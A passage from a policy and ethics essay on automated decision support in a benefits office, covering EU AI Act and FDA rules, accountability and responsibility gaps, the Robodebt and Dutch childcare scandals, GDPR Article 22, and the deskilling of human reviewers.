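Lara and Deckers's own proposal, the Socratic assistant, would do this, questioning its users about their reasons and leaving the conclusion to them. Lara (2021) defends the same approach in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, arguing that AI could outdo human teachers at improving people morally only if it built their capacity to decide reflectively, rather than influencing their behaviour directly. Such an assistant fits premises 2 and 3 better than any other tool in this section, because it offers no answer to copy and gives the user practice in reasoning.

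An assistant's questions can still influence decisions. If an assistant at the benefits office always asked about undeclared income and never about missing payslips, caseworkers would probably refuse more people, even though it never recommended a refusal. Questions also take time. If they added four minutes to each of 10,000 claims a month, caseworkers would spend about 667 more hours a month on claims, so the office would have to justify the assistant by better decisions, now or later.

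The moral argument is also somewhat weaker when applied to office work. A person who uses a moral adviser is trying to become better by their own standards, and has a strong claim to reach their own conclusions. A caseworker is deciding about somebody else's rent. The claimant has no particular interest in the caseworker's intellectual growth and may be harmed by mistakes the caseworker makes while learning. For the claimant, the caseworker's autonomy matters only if it leads to better or more accountable decisions.

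### The exemption in the EU AI Act

European law already reflects part of the argument. The EU AI Act places its strictest rules for permitted systems on those it calls "high-risk", including requirements on accuracy and human oversight. Annex III lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including education, employment and essential public benefits. The list covers software for deciding who is eligible for help with rent.

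Article 6(3), as given on the European Commission's *Article 6* page, exempts an Annex III system from high-risk classification if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". A system qualifies by meeting any one of four conditions. The table applies them to the benefits office, using examples adapted from the Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026).

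| Condition | Software that could qualify | Software that would not |
|---|---|---|
| It performs a narrow procedural task | Files documents in fixed folders or spots incomplete forms | Labels documents "useful" or "less useful" |
| It improves the result of a completed human activity | Flags a contradiction in a caseworker's finished decision | Replaces the decision with a substantially different one |
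| It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them | Shows that recent refusals differ from earlier ones, so that a person can investigate | Proposes answers on live claims |
| It does preparatory work for an assessment | Finds the legal provisions relevant to a type of claim | Recommends granting or refusing a particular claim |

This supports premise 1, because the exemption depends on how little the machine decides, but it gives much less support to premise 2. The European Commission states that a provider, the company that develops the system, can't exempt it simply by requiring a human to take part. In the Commission's view, a specific recommendation plays a decisive role even when a person makes the decision. Most of what people call decision support would therefore remain high-risk. The Commission also treats recruitment software as high-risk in an example where the software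 scores applicants' answers and the ranking determines who gets an interview.

The second row of the table depends on the word "improve". The Commission notes that lawmakers chose it rather than "review", and reads this as excluding tools that produce a materially different result. A program may therefore point out that a refusal letter contradicts the wage record, but it loses the exemption if its purpose is to supply a different decision. This happens to favour tools that teach, since a caseworker who sees only the contradiction has to work out what follows from it.

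Despite the exemption, a system on the Annex III list is always high-risk if it profiles people. Profiling means automatically using personal data to evaluate things such as a person's work performance, health, reliability or economic situation. A fraud score for claimants is a clear example. Sorting people by age is not necessarily profiling, because it can be done without predicting or judging anything about them.

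The rule on profiling could apply to the tools that teach best. A good tutor adapts to the pupil, so a program that taught caseworkers might track which mistakes each one made and how quickly they improved. Such tracking looks like an evaluation of their performance at work. The Commission gives a similar example, in which software that looks for unusual recruitment decisions loses the exemption because it also evaluates the recruiters. A simpler program that gave everyone the same lesson could keep the exemption.

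The provider judges for itself whether a system qualifies. It must document its reasoning before selling the system and register the system in an EU database. Authorities can ask for the documents, overrule the provider, and fine it if it misclassified the system to avoid the rules. A provider also cannot escape the rules by splitting one system into several harmless-looking parts, because the Commission assesses parts that jointly influence a decision, including AI agents, as a single system.

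These high-risk rules do not yet apply to Annex III systems because the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. The Omnibus also added paragraphs to Article 6 about safety components in products but left Article 6(3) unchanged. The Commission's guidelines are a non-binding draft from May 2026. According to *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026), from the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

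### The American rule on clinical software

American law goes further towards premise 2. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress excluded some clinical decision support software from the legal definition of a medical device, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) doesn't regulate it as one. To be excluded, software must meet four criteria. It must not process medical images or certain other signals, such as those from diagnostic devices (Cooley, *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, 2026). Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support CDS software guidance* (2026) lists the other three. The software must display, analyse or print medical information, and it must be intended to support or give recommendations to a health professional. It must also let the professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that the maker does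 not intend the professional to rely primarily on them when diagnosing or treating a patient.

If a program recommends an antibiotic and displays the lab results and treatment guideline behind the choice, a doctor can check whether the guideline fits the patient. This ability to check is a major reason for the exclusion. A program that gave the same recommendation without its basis would fail the fourth criterion, even if it were more accurate. The exclusion doesn't cover software for patients or caregivers. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the FDA's guidance on the criteria, confirms that the agency's existing policies still apply to device software for these users.

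The FDA replaced its 2022 version of this guidance on 6 January 2026, then replaced that revision with the current text on 29 January. Congress's four criteria stayed the same, but the FDA now interprets one of them more leniently. *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*, by the consultancy Hardian Health, reports that the guidance more explicitly permits software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list of options.

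Software that gives a doctor a single, specific recommendation can thus escape device regulation in the United States, while software that gives a caseworker one about a benefit claim would stay in the European high-risk category. The rules cover different fields, and doctors have years of training that many caseworkers lack, but the rules also differ on what makes advice safe. The Commission looks mainly at how far the output shapes the decision, whereas Congress was willing to accept influential advice if a competent person could examine the basis for it.

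A doctor with two minutes per patient may never open the guideline, but the software would still meet the criterion because it lets the doctor examine the grounds.

### How far the conclusion reaches

Even if all three premises are true, they support reducing only the supervision of the tool. The office would still need to check what the caseworkers and the software decided together.

Suppose the software's summaries leave out a disability supplement on 100 claims a month. Competent caseworkers miss the omission because the summaries read well and nothing in them looks wrong, so 100 people receive too little. An audit of final decisions against the original documents could find the mistake. But the office might have cancelled that audit because its caseworkers were competent, and might also have stopped supervising them because the software was so good.

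Premise 2 makes this kind of audit necessary, because the office can't know that caseworkers are catching the software's errors unless somebody checks the results. If the audits went well for a year, that record would give the office a reason to do fewer of them, which the label "decision support" does not.

Another difficulty is that people often describe a tool by the main role its designer had in mind, such as advising or teaching, while the risk depends on how people use it. The European Union's AI Act also relies heavily on intention. Article 3 defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use its provider specifies in instructions, sales materials and technical documents. The Act has a separate term for reasonably foreseeable misuse, but the Commission classifies Annex III systems by their intended purpose, which the provider must assess before putting them on the market.

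Suppose the benefits office buys a program that looks up legal provisions. The program could be exempt because this is preparatory work. Managers then expect a decision every three minutes, and caseworkers start pasting in whole applications and asking whether the claimant qualifies. The program answers. No one has changed its instructions or its marketing, but it now recommends decisions on individual claims. The use of a teaching tool could change in the same way if busy staff skipped the lesson and copied the answer.

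The new paragraphs on safety components show how a law can take into account consequences as well as intentions. Under the European Union's amendment, software used solely for purposes such as convenience or service efficiency doesn't count as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Article 6(3) has no equivalent provision for an exempt system whose users come to rely on it. An office could check for such reliance itself by recording how staff use the tool, how long they spend on each claim, and how often they depart from its suggestions.

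### The two premises that need evidence

The argument depends on two assumptions, that people who take a tool's advice still make the decisions and that they learn. A description of the tool can't establish either. Caseworkers who nearly always follow the software might be deciding well, because it is usually right, or might have stopped deciding at all. A trial in which an AI agent advised analysts is directly relevant to this question. Testing whether people learn requires experiments that take the tool away and measure unaided performance, since people who had learned nothing would probably also do well with the tool.

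Research on human-machine teams has mostly neglected learning. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined 74 studies behind the well-known finding that people and AI together do worse on average than the better of the two alone. The typical study had one session and no practice, and the median number of tasks was 30. Only 10 of the studies included conditions in which participants were told whether they had been right. The finding therefore comes mostly from people who had little chance to learn when to trust the machine.

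Berger and colleagues measured synergy as the difference between the human-AI team and its better member, in standard deviations. When people got explanations of the AI's output but no feedback, the estimate was −0.31, with a 95 percent credible interval from −0.48 to −0.11. With both explanations and feedback it was 0.3, but the interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48, so the true effect could be zero or slightly negative. No study varied feedback experimentally, and studies that gave feedback may have differed in other ways. Still, the American rule on clinical software relies on showing professionals the basis for a recommendation, which may not be enough if explanations help mainly when people also find out whether the advice was right.

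Designers also have to choose whether a tool should aim for accuracy or learning. Harvard's engineering school describes a program by Zana Buçinca and colleagues that decides from moment to moment whether to show a full recommendation, give part of an explanation or withhold the answer. The researchers can train it to maximise immediate accuracy or longer-term learning. In online experiments with 316 and 964 people, who chose exercise plans for fictitious patients, participants made better decisions with the accuracy version than with a standard tool that always gave a recommendation and an explanation. They had the program's help when they made these decisions, so the results support premise 2 more than premise 3. The results also suggest that an office that wants its staff to learn should ask for a tool designed to teach them.

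The benefits office would find it hard to provide the feedback, because few wrongful refusals are discovered. It would have to investigate a sample of refusals thoroughly, which would take some of the hours the software saved.

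## The accountability objection

Software can make fewer mistakes than caseworkers and still leave someone wrongly refused benefits with nobody to complain to. Many critics of automated decisions think a public office owes people more than a low error rate. They think somebody should answer for its mistakes, and claimants should be able to find out why they were refused and challenge the refusal. Some also think a person should make the decision. If the critics are right, a benefits office can't justify handing refusals to software just by showing that the software is faster or more accurate.

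### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described the problem of blame in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). People normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible for the harm it does because they could have predicted and prevented it. Prediction and prevention are much harder when a machine learns from data, because its programmers don't write the rules it ends up following, and those rules may keep changing after its release. Matthias argues that it would be unfair to blame people for behaviour they could neither foresee nor control, which leaves nobody to hold responsible. He doesn't think society can realistically avoid this gap by giving up such machines.

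Suppose the benefits office's software learns from old decisions that people who have moved three times in a year rarely qualify. The city then starts rehousing people fleeing domestic violence. They move often and do qualify, but the software refuses 60 of them before anyone notices. The developers tested the software carefully, the manager read an encouraging accuracy report, and no caseworker saw the claims.

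Someone may still be responsible here. The managers could not have predicted these 60 refusals, but they could have predicted that software trained on old claims would sometimes fail on new kinds of claimant, and they let it refuse people without a check. Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), argues that ordinary ways of holding people responsible are flexible enough to cope with such cases. The law could also make the office compensate people for every wrongful refusal, whether or not anyone was at fault.

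Some of the accountability gap remains even if the office took every reasonable precaution. But competent caseworkers also make blameless mistakes, so automation didn't create this problem. When the office automates, it does lose a person who can say what they were thinking when they refused the claim.

### Reasons and a way to object

A claimant may want reasons even when the refusal is correct. John Danaher explains why in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), where "algocracy" means rule by algorithm. He draws on the political philosopher David Estlund, who denied that knowing best gives experts a right to rule. Danaher thinks a public decision is legitimate only if both the procedure and the result are acceptable, and people must be able to understand the procedure and take part in it. On this view, if an algorithm is too complex for them to follow, good results don't make its decisions legitimate.

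Danaher considers two responses: keeping algorithms out of public decisions, or finding ways for people to understand and participate in them. Danaher doubts that either will work without sacrificing other things people value, since resisting algorithms means giving up their benefits.

This argument seems too pessimistic for a benefits office. Eligibility for rent support depends mostly on written rules, and software that applies those rules can print every step: the income it counted, the threshold it used and how far the claimant's income exceeded it. Few caseworkers explain their decisions so fully. The argument is much stronger against a learned score that combines hundreds of facts about a person. A language model could write a fluent explanation of such a score, but the explanation might have little to do with how the system calculated it.

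Giving reasons also helps the office find its mistakes. In the earlier example of hidden errors, the software wrongly refused 480 people in a month and only 48 of them appealed. If clearer letters persuaded half of the 480 to appeal, the office would learn of 240 wrongful refusals. The argument from better outcomes depends on an accurate count of errors, so its supporters also have reason to want refusals that people can understand and contest.

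### A right to a human decision

Some critics want a person to decide, however well an automated decision is explained. Bhorat defends a qualified version of this view in *The Right To Be Free From Automation*. Bhorat accepts that automation can make renewing a driving licence less painful, but wants people to sit "at the apex" of decisions that materially affect them, with ways to challenge the use of automated systems. One of Bhorat's concerns is that a society that automates moral and political choices may get worse at making them, because people learn to make them well through practice.

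This is almost the reverse of Lobel's proposed right to an automated decision. The law professor Aziz Huq examines the case for it in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) and rejects it as a general right. Huq considers four possible justifications:

- People might decide more accurately across the whole population.
- The person affected has an interest in taking part and receiving reasons.
- A machine's decision might be too poorly reasoned, or too little tailored to the individual.
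- Machine decisions might harm people other than the one being judged.

None of these reasons supports a human decision in every case. The machine is sometimes more accurate. A caseworker who reads a file for half an hour without meeting the claimant gives them little chance to participate. Caseworkers also generalise from types of people they have seen before.

Huq proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead. A system is well calibrated if its estimates match what happens, so that of every 100 claimants it rates as 80 percent likely to qualify, about 80 do. This would protect claimants as a group, but the system can still be wrong about the other 20. A single claimant also can't tell from one refusal letter whether the system is calibrated, so someone has to examine thousands of decisions for them.

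Huq's criticism seems right about calculating eligibility. It is less convincing for decisions that require judgment about unusual circumstances, such as whether to waive a repayment because a claimant was caring for a dying parent. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, accepts that a general right may be unwise, but follows Reuben Binns in arguing that justice to individuals requires human judgment when a decision involves ethical and contextual analysis. A right limited to those decisions would let the office automate most of its work.

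### Tracking and tracing

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven offer a way to keep people responsible without involving a person in every decision. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), written with weapons and self-driving cars in mind, sets two conditions.

The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. The benefits office exists to help people on low incomes keep their homes. When its software refuses the woman from the earlier example, whose employer never gave her a payslip, it responds to a missing document rather than to her poverty, so it fails to track the office's reasons. The office could test for such failures by altering claims. The decision should change as the rules require if a claimant loses a job, but stay the same if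 only the claimant's surname changes.

The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and to appreciate that others can rightly hold them responsible for those effects. The office could easily fail this condition even with plenty of staff, because each person involved meets only part of it. The supplier's engineer understands the model but knows nothing about benefits and never expects to face a claimant. The manager expects to face complaints but doesn't understand the model. The caseworker who signs the refusal has only three minutes and a summary to work with.

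The office could meet the condition by teaching one senior manager how the software fails and announcing that this manager answers for it. The software might then be under meaningful human control even if it refused claims with no human involved in the decision, while an office where caseworkers sign every decision might lack that control.

The two conditions don't guarantee control in the sense of actual power, because a system could track the office's reasons perfectly this month and stop doing so next month, when the rules change. The responsible manager must also be able to suspend the software and reverse its decisions, or the office has only shifted the blame to someone more senior.

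### People who absorb the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for someone in that position. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Similarly, the person absorbs the blame for an accident they had little control over, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Elish's examples include the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the pilots of Air France Flight 447.

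The fatal Uber crash in Arizona had a similar legal aftermath. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company but charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver was reportedly watching a video at the time and so was at fault. But Uber had designed a job in which one person had to stay alert for hours while a car mostly drove itself.

Green describes a clearer example from Detroit, where police wrongly arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system produced a false match. The three companies behind the system and the police chief all blamed the officers. The chief said that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed," yet admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. The officers did investigate badly, but the chief's department chose to give them such an unreliable tool.

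A person who only appears to decide can also mislead the public. In *Strange Loops*, Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019) distinguish whether a human is in the loop from whether one appears to be. They call a process that looks human but is automatic "skeuomorphic humanity", after designs that imitate an older object. Suppose the office's refusal letters carry a caseworker's name, although software made the decision. A claimant might spend a week writing to that caseworker about circumstances the caseworker never considered and can't now take into account.

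Brennan-Marquez and colleagues point out that the deception also harms political debate, since citizens can't properly discuss whether to automate a kind of decision if they believe that people are still making it. They accept some automation if it is done openly. Efficiency may outweigh other concerns in low-stakes, routine enforcement, and people may prefer a machine to run a lottery because they want no human judgment about who deserves to win.

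Organisations also have a legal motive to exaggerate the human's role. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, compare vague assurances about a "human in the loop" to greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate how environmentally friendly they are. They note that some rights under European data protection law apply only to solely automated decisions, so a company that mentions a human reviewer may avoid having to explain its decisions.

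Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, tested how responsible overseers themselves feel. They had 274 people watch videos of a self-flying delivery drone in ten critical situations. Each time, participants saw six possible actions and had up to seven seconds to pick one or reject them all. A simulated AI let some participants choose any of the six, and greyed out the unsafe actions for others, leaving them four, two or one. In the last situation the drone crashed whatever participants did, and they then rated how responsible everyone was.

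People with only one selectable action felt less responsible than people with two, four or six. They also felt that they had known less and had contributed less to the crash. Felt responsibility did not differ significantly among the groups with at least two actions. But the single-action group was also the only one that made better decisions, and it decided faster.

The participants were not trained overseers and no real drone crashed. Faas and colleagues measured how responsible people felt, not how much others would blame them. Ratings of the developer's responsibility did not change significantly, so there was no sign that the responsibility overseers no longer felt had shifted to the developer. Participants with only one selectable action could still reject it, but they did so in about 3 percent of decisions.

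If the benefits office's screen let caseworkers only refuse a claim or send it back, they might well feel that a refusal wasn't their doing, even though their names would be on it. An office that wants someone to take responsibility for refusals would do better to give that person real choices, or to acknowledge that they have none.

### Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits affair

Two scandals show how differently a benefits system can fail with and without people checking individual cases.

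From 2015, Australia's government used an automated scheme, later nicknamed Robodebt, to recover supposed overpayments of benefits. Software compared the income people reported every fortnight with their annual income in tax records. When the two didn't match, it often spread the annual figure evenly over the year. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in six months of work, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other six. Averaging gives A$1,000 for each of the year's 26 fortnights, so the software would wrongly calculate that this person earned A$1,000 a fortnight while reporting no income.

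Officials had previously looked into such mismatches themselves, often by asking employers for pay records. Under Robodebt, the people who received the letters had to find old payslips and disprove the debt. The government had been making about 20,000 such inquiries a year, and the automated scheme soon reached about 20,000 a week. The scheme was faster and cheaper because it removed the step that would have revealed the errors.

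In 2021, Australia's Federal Court approved a settlement and found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from some 381,000 of them. In 2023, a royal commission, a powerful form of public inquiry, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

The Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to score applications for childcare benefits and sent the riskiest to staff for a manual check. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the staff received no information about why the model had given an application a high score. They therefore couldn't tell whether a high score had a sound basis or resulted from prejudice. The Dutch data protection authority later found that the tax authority had unlawfully used applicants' nationality in the model, and fined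 it 2.75 million euros for this and other unlawful uses of nationality data.

The law then made the consequences of a suspicion much worse, because if parents couldn't prove they had paid a small part of their childcare costs, the authority often reclaimed the whole year's benefit, which could come to tens of thousands of euros. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021, and by 2025 the state had recognised roughly 40,000 parents as victims.

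Caseworkers would probably have stopped many of the Australian debts if they had telephoned employers, but not if the government had told them to apply the averaging rule. The Dutch officials might have done better if they had known the reasons for each score, but they would still have been working under a law that ruined families over small errors. In both countries, the worst mistake was in a rule that applied to everyone and that individual reviewers had little power over.

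Neither affair fits Matthias's account very well. Robodebt's software did not learn, and before the scheme began, officials had received legal advice that averaging was inconsistent with the law. The Dutch model did learn, but people chose its inputs and wrote the repayment rules. Investigators could identify those responsible, but nobody held them to account until years after the first complaints. For a benefits office, such a delay seems a more likely danger than a harm for which nobody is to blame.

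### What the law requires

Legislators have generally responded by requiring some human involvement, but they give it to different people at different times.

| Law | Starting point | Who gets powers |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Bans solely automated decisions with significant effects, with three exceptions | The claimant, who can obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision |
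| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Allows high-risk systems if people can oversee them effectively | The overseer, who must be able to understand, override and stop the system |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Allows most solely automated decisions with safeguards | The claimant, who can learn of the decision, respond, obtain human intervention and contest it |

Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's general data protection law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. It allows them when they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. A public benefits office would normally need an authorising law, and that law must contain suitable safeguards.

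The word "solely" seems to give offices a reason to add a token reviewer. The Court of Justice of the European Union made this workaround harder in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, and she asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her. It told her the score and broadly how it calculated scores, but kept the details secret. It also said that its customers made the actual decisions.

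The CJEU ruled that calculating the score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan. The CJEU reasoned that treating the score as mere preparation would leave a gap in the law. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score because the bank officially made the decision, but the bank could not explain how SCHUFA had calculated it. The court also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if the person affected never invokes it.

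This ruling answers much of Binns and Veale's criticism that the law applies only to the final step. At the benefits office, a fraud score could count as a decision if caseworkers refused nearly everyone with a high score, even though a caseworker signed each refusal. The court didn't specify how often caseworkers would have to disagree with the score before it stopped counting as a decision. If they refused 95 percent of people with high scores, the office would probably be making automated decisions, but it is hard to say whether it would be at 60 percent.

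The European Commission has proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of a wider revision of digital law. In *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the digital rights network EDRi welcomed an early draft from the member states that appeared to drop that change. The member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), but they still have to negotiate the final text with the European Parliament.

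In the AI Act, the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that overseers can understand the systems' limits, interpret and override their outputs, and halt them. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. But Article 14 doesn't require evidence that overseers catch errors, and being aware of a bias may not be enough to overcome it.

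Article 14 also does not require a person to approve each benefit decision. Oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context. Two people must separately confirm a result before anyone acts on it only when the system performs remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, and even that rule has exceptions. A supervisor who watches the benefits software and can stop it might therefore satisfy Article 14, although the office would still need to comply with the GDPR.

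The AI Act's exemption for minor tasks, described in the previous section, would not cover a system like the Dutch one. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page treats software that flags benefit applications for investigation as high-risk even when a case handler takes over, because a flag can lead to delay, suspension or refusal. Article 14 and the Act's other high-risk rules will apply to such software from 2 December 2027, according to the Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

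The United Kingdom, by contrast, has relaxed its rules. It kept the GDPR after leaving the European Union, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces the general ban on solely automated decisions with permission to make them, subject to the safeguards in the table. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive information such as health data, which many benefit claims contain. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement", so having a person approve decisions without reviewing them shouldn't be enough to avoid the safeguards.

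The British approach gives up a check before the decision and relies on claimants to object afterwards. That is reasonable when a mistake is easy to notice and quick to reverse, but bad for someone who loses their home while waiting for the review or who doesn't understand the letter. Green similarly criticizes rights to human intervention in general for making people who have already suffered harm responsible for putting it right.

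### Green's alternative

Green surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, 14 stressed human discretion, and seven asked for "meaningful" human input. Green argues that all three approaches depend on oversight that most research suggests reviewers can't reliably provide. Later experiments can help settle whether they can. Green also argues that the policies make matters worse by making bad systems look safe.

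One of Green's examples is *State v. Loomis*, in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consult the COMPAS risk score when sentencing. The court was worried about errors and bias, so it relied on judges to use their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this contradicts the reason for using the score, which can improve sentences only by changing some of them.

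Green proposes replacing faith in individual reviewers with two stages of institutional oversight. In the first, an agency must justify the system in writing before using it. It must show that the use doesn't cross a "red line", such as a violation of basic rights that greater accuracy can't fix. It must then consider how much discretion the decision needs and how far the algorithm can be trusted. The table adapts Green's four combinations of discretion and trust to the benefits office.

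| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only people decide, for example when wage records are unreliable | Only people decide, for example whether a carer's hardship excuses a debt |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only software decides, for example whether income is below a fixed limit | Mainly or only people decide, perhaps with software that gathers evidence |

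If the agency wants people and software to work together, it must also test the combination. Green suggests quick experiments with members of the public, then experiments with the staff who would use the system, and then monitoring once it is in use. Green thinks the default assumption should be that the agency's reviewers don't help, so the agency would have to prove that they do.

In the second stage, the agency publishes its justification, and the public or an elected body decides whether to approve the system. Green models this stage on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to get the council's approval before using surveillance technology. The council discusses the departments' reports at a public meeting.

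This proposal allows less human control in some cases. Green would let a well-tested system that checks income against a fixed limit make the decisions, and warns that too much human involvement could make them worse. The office would stop reviewing those claims individually, but only after its leaders had publicly explained why that was safe.

### What institutional oversight can't replace

Green's approach would do the most to close the responsibility gap. A manager who has signed a public justification can't easily claim that nobody could have known about the risks it describes, or blame a caseworker for following the software. The approach also largely meets the tracing condition, provided the manager understands the system and can stop it. Compensation for blameless errors would still need a separate rule.

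Public approval is less reliable protection against a harsh policy. An elected body might have approved either system, since Australian ministers wanted the savings Robodebt promised and the Dutch parliament had supported a tough line on benefit fraud. A written justification could still have helped in Australia, because whoever wrote it would have had to explain why income averaging was lawful when officials had advice that it wasn't.

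Institutions can also ignore what their own checks find. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the Australian tribunal that hears benefit appeals, ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal against the ruling or stop the scheme, which continued for more than two years. Dutch parents also appealed, but the country's highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing repayments until 2019. An appeal that corrects one claim does little for other claimants unless someone has a duty to look for the same error in their files.

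Green's two stages also happen before the office refuses anyone, so they do little for a person who wants to know why it refused them. Danaher's demand for understanding and participation applies to that person as well as to the voters who approved the system. The office would still have to send them a letter stating the facts and rules behind the refusal, and offer an appeal to someone with the time, information and authority to reverse it. For people who could lose their homes, it might also need to keep paying until the appeal ends.

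No audit or public vote can satisfy someone who thinks dignity requires a human decision before every refusal. The office would have to have staff decide every refusal, though software could still grant claims. Huq's criticism gives the office good reason to resist this requirement as a general rule. On the weaker view of dignity, a hearing would be enough.

Giving every refused claimant such a hearing would take less time than the office saves through automation. If software decides all 10,000 claims and refuses 3,000, the office saves the 5,000 hours a month that caseworkers now spend on those claims. A half-hour conversation with each refused claimant would take 1,500 hours, leaving 3,500 for audits, appeals and savings. An office that says it has no time to explain its refusals has therefore probably decided to use those hours for something else.

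## The dependence objection

Suppose the benefits office automates its claims, gives every refused claimant a hearing and still saves 3,500 hours a month. Three years later the software fails, and the office needs its caseworkers to decide claims by hand again. Some have left, and the others haven't worked out a claimant's income since the change. The office had tracked the hours it saved each month but not the decline in its ability to work without the software.

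People who raise this objection can accept that the efficiency gain is real. They argue that relying on the machine may erode the skills people need to check it, correct it or do without it, so that an office which gives up control over some decisions can't later take that control back.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about largely automated industrial plants. Designers automate a plant because they think its operators are unreliable. They then leave the operators the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate, usually monitoring the machine and taking over when it fails.

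An operator who takes over from an automated system needs more skill than usual, because something is already wrong with the process, but has had less practice than before automation. After years of monitoring, even a once-experienced operator may control the process as a novice would, making it swing back and forth around the target instead of moving it smoothly to a new level. The operator then can't easily tell whether the swings come from a fault or from their own handling.

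Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of the time were "riding on" the skills of people who had once run them by hand, skills that later operators wouldn't have. The benefits office could easily make the same mistake when it tests human review. In the first year, its reviewers have decided thousands of claims themselves. Ten years later, many of its reviewers have never decided one, but the office may still be relying on the results of the first test.

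Bainbridge's final irony is that the most successful systems may need the most spending on training, because operators so rarely have to step in. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) models this mathematically, with workers learning partly from the machine's output when it works and partly from doing the task alone when it fails. Even a fully engaged worker closes at most a share φπ(1 − π) of their skill gap in each period, where π is the chance that the machine works and φ reflects how fast people learn. Since π(1 − π) is 0.09 at π = 0.9 and about 0.01 at π = 0.99, a machine that fails a tenth as often reduces this maximum to about a ninth.

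In other models, this can reduce the gain itself. *Adopting AI Technologies without Traps* (2026) summarises work by Bondi and Johnson, who find that standard measures of productivity may overstate AI's long-term benefits because they don't fully count changes in workers' skills. In *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026), a more capable but no more reliable AI can lower productivity because, although it helps workers at any given skill level, it also moves people down to lower levels. These models show that a present gain can turn into a loss, but not that it usually does. That depends on how fast people lose skill in practice, which only experiments can measure.

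### Four problems for a person who checks a machine

In 2019 the philosopher John Zerilli and three co-authors distinguished four difficulties that people have when they supervise a reliable machine. The difficulties concern people's capacity, attention and attitude, and whether their skills stay current.

Capacity is how much a person can work out. If a fraud score combines several hundred facts about a claimant, a caseworker with three minutes per case can't repeat the calculation. Checking the score is even harder, as Bainbridge noticed, if the office bought the software because caseworkers judge such cases badly.

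People stop paying attention when little happens. A reviewer who spends three minutes on each claim will encounter a mistake every 75 minutes on average if the software gets 4 percent of claims wrong, but only every ten hours if it gets 0.5 percent wrong. Bainbridge cites studies in which even highly motivated people couldn't watch an uneventful display effectively for more than about half an hour.

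Attitude concerns how much the caseworker trusts the software. Suppose a claimant writes to say that the wage record on file belongs to a cousin with the same name. The caseworker is alert and could telephone the employer. But the software has been right for months, so the caseworker assumes its result already accounts for this and signs the refusal.

Currency is whether a person's skills are up to date. A caseworker who hasn't assessed a self-employed claimant for two years may have forgotten which expenses count and not realize it until the software stops working.

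The remedies differ, since a rest break may restore attention but won't help someone who has forgotten the rules on self-employment. Zerilli and colleagues focus on attitude and are pessimistic about it because, in the research they review, experts grow complacent much as novices do and training largely fails to prevent it.

### Why a better machine can be more dangerous

People stay alert when a machine often fails, because they have learned not to trust it. When a machine almost never fails, it hardly matters whether they are alert. Zerilli and colleagues therefore think the danger is greatest with machines that are reliable enough to win people's trust but still make mistakes that matter.

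Invented figures for the office's 10,000 monthly claims show how this could happen. For simplicity, they leave out the correct decisions that reviewers spoil.

| Software's error rate | Errors | Share that reviewers catch | Errors they miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 80% | 200 |
| 4% | 400 | 25% | 300 |
| 0.5% | 50 | 0% | 50 |

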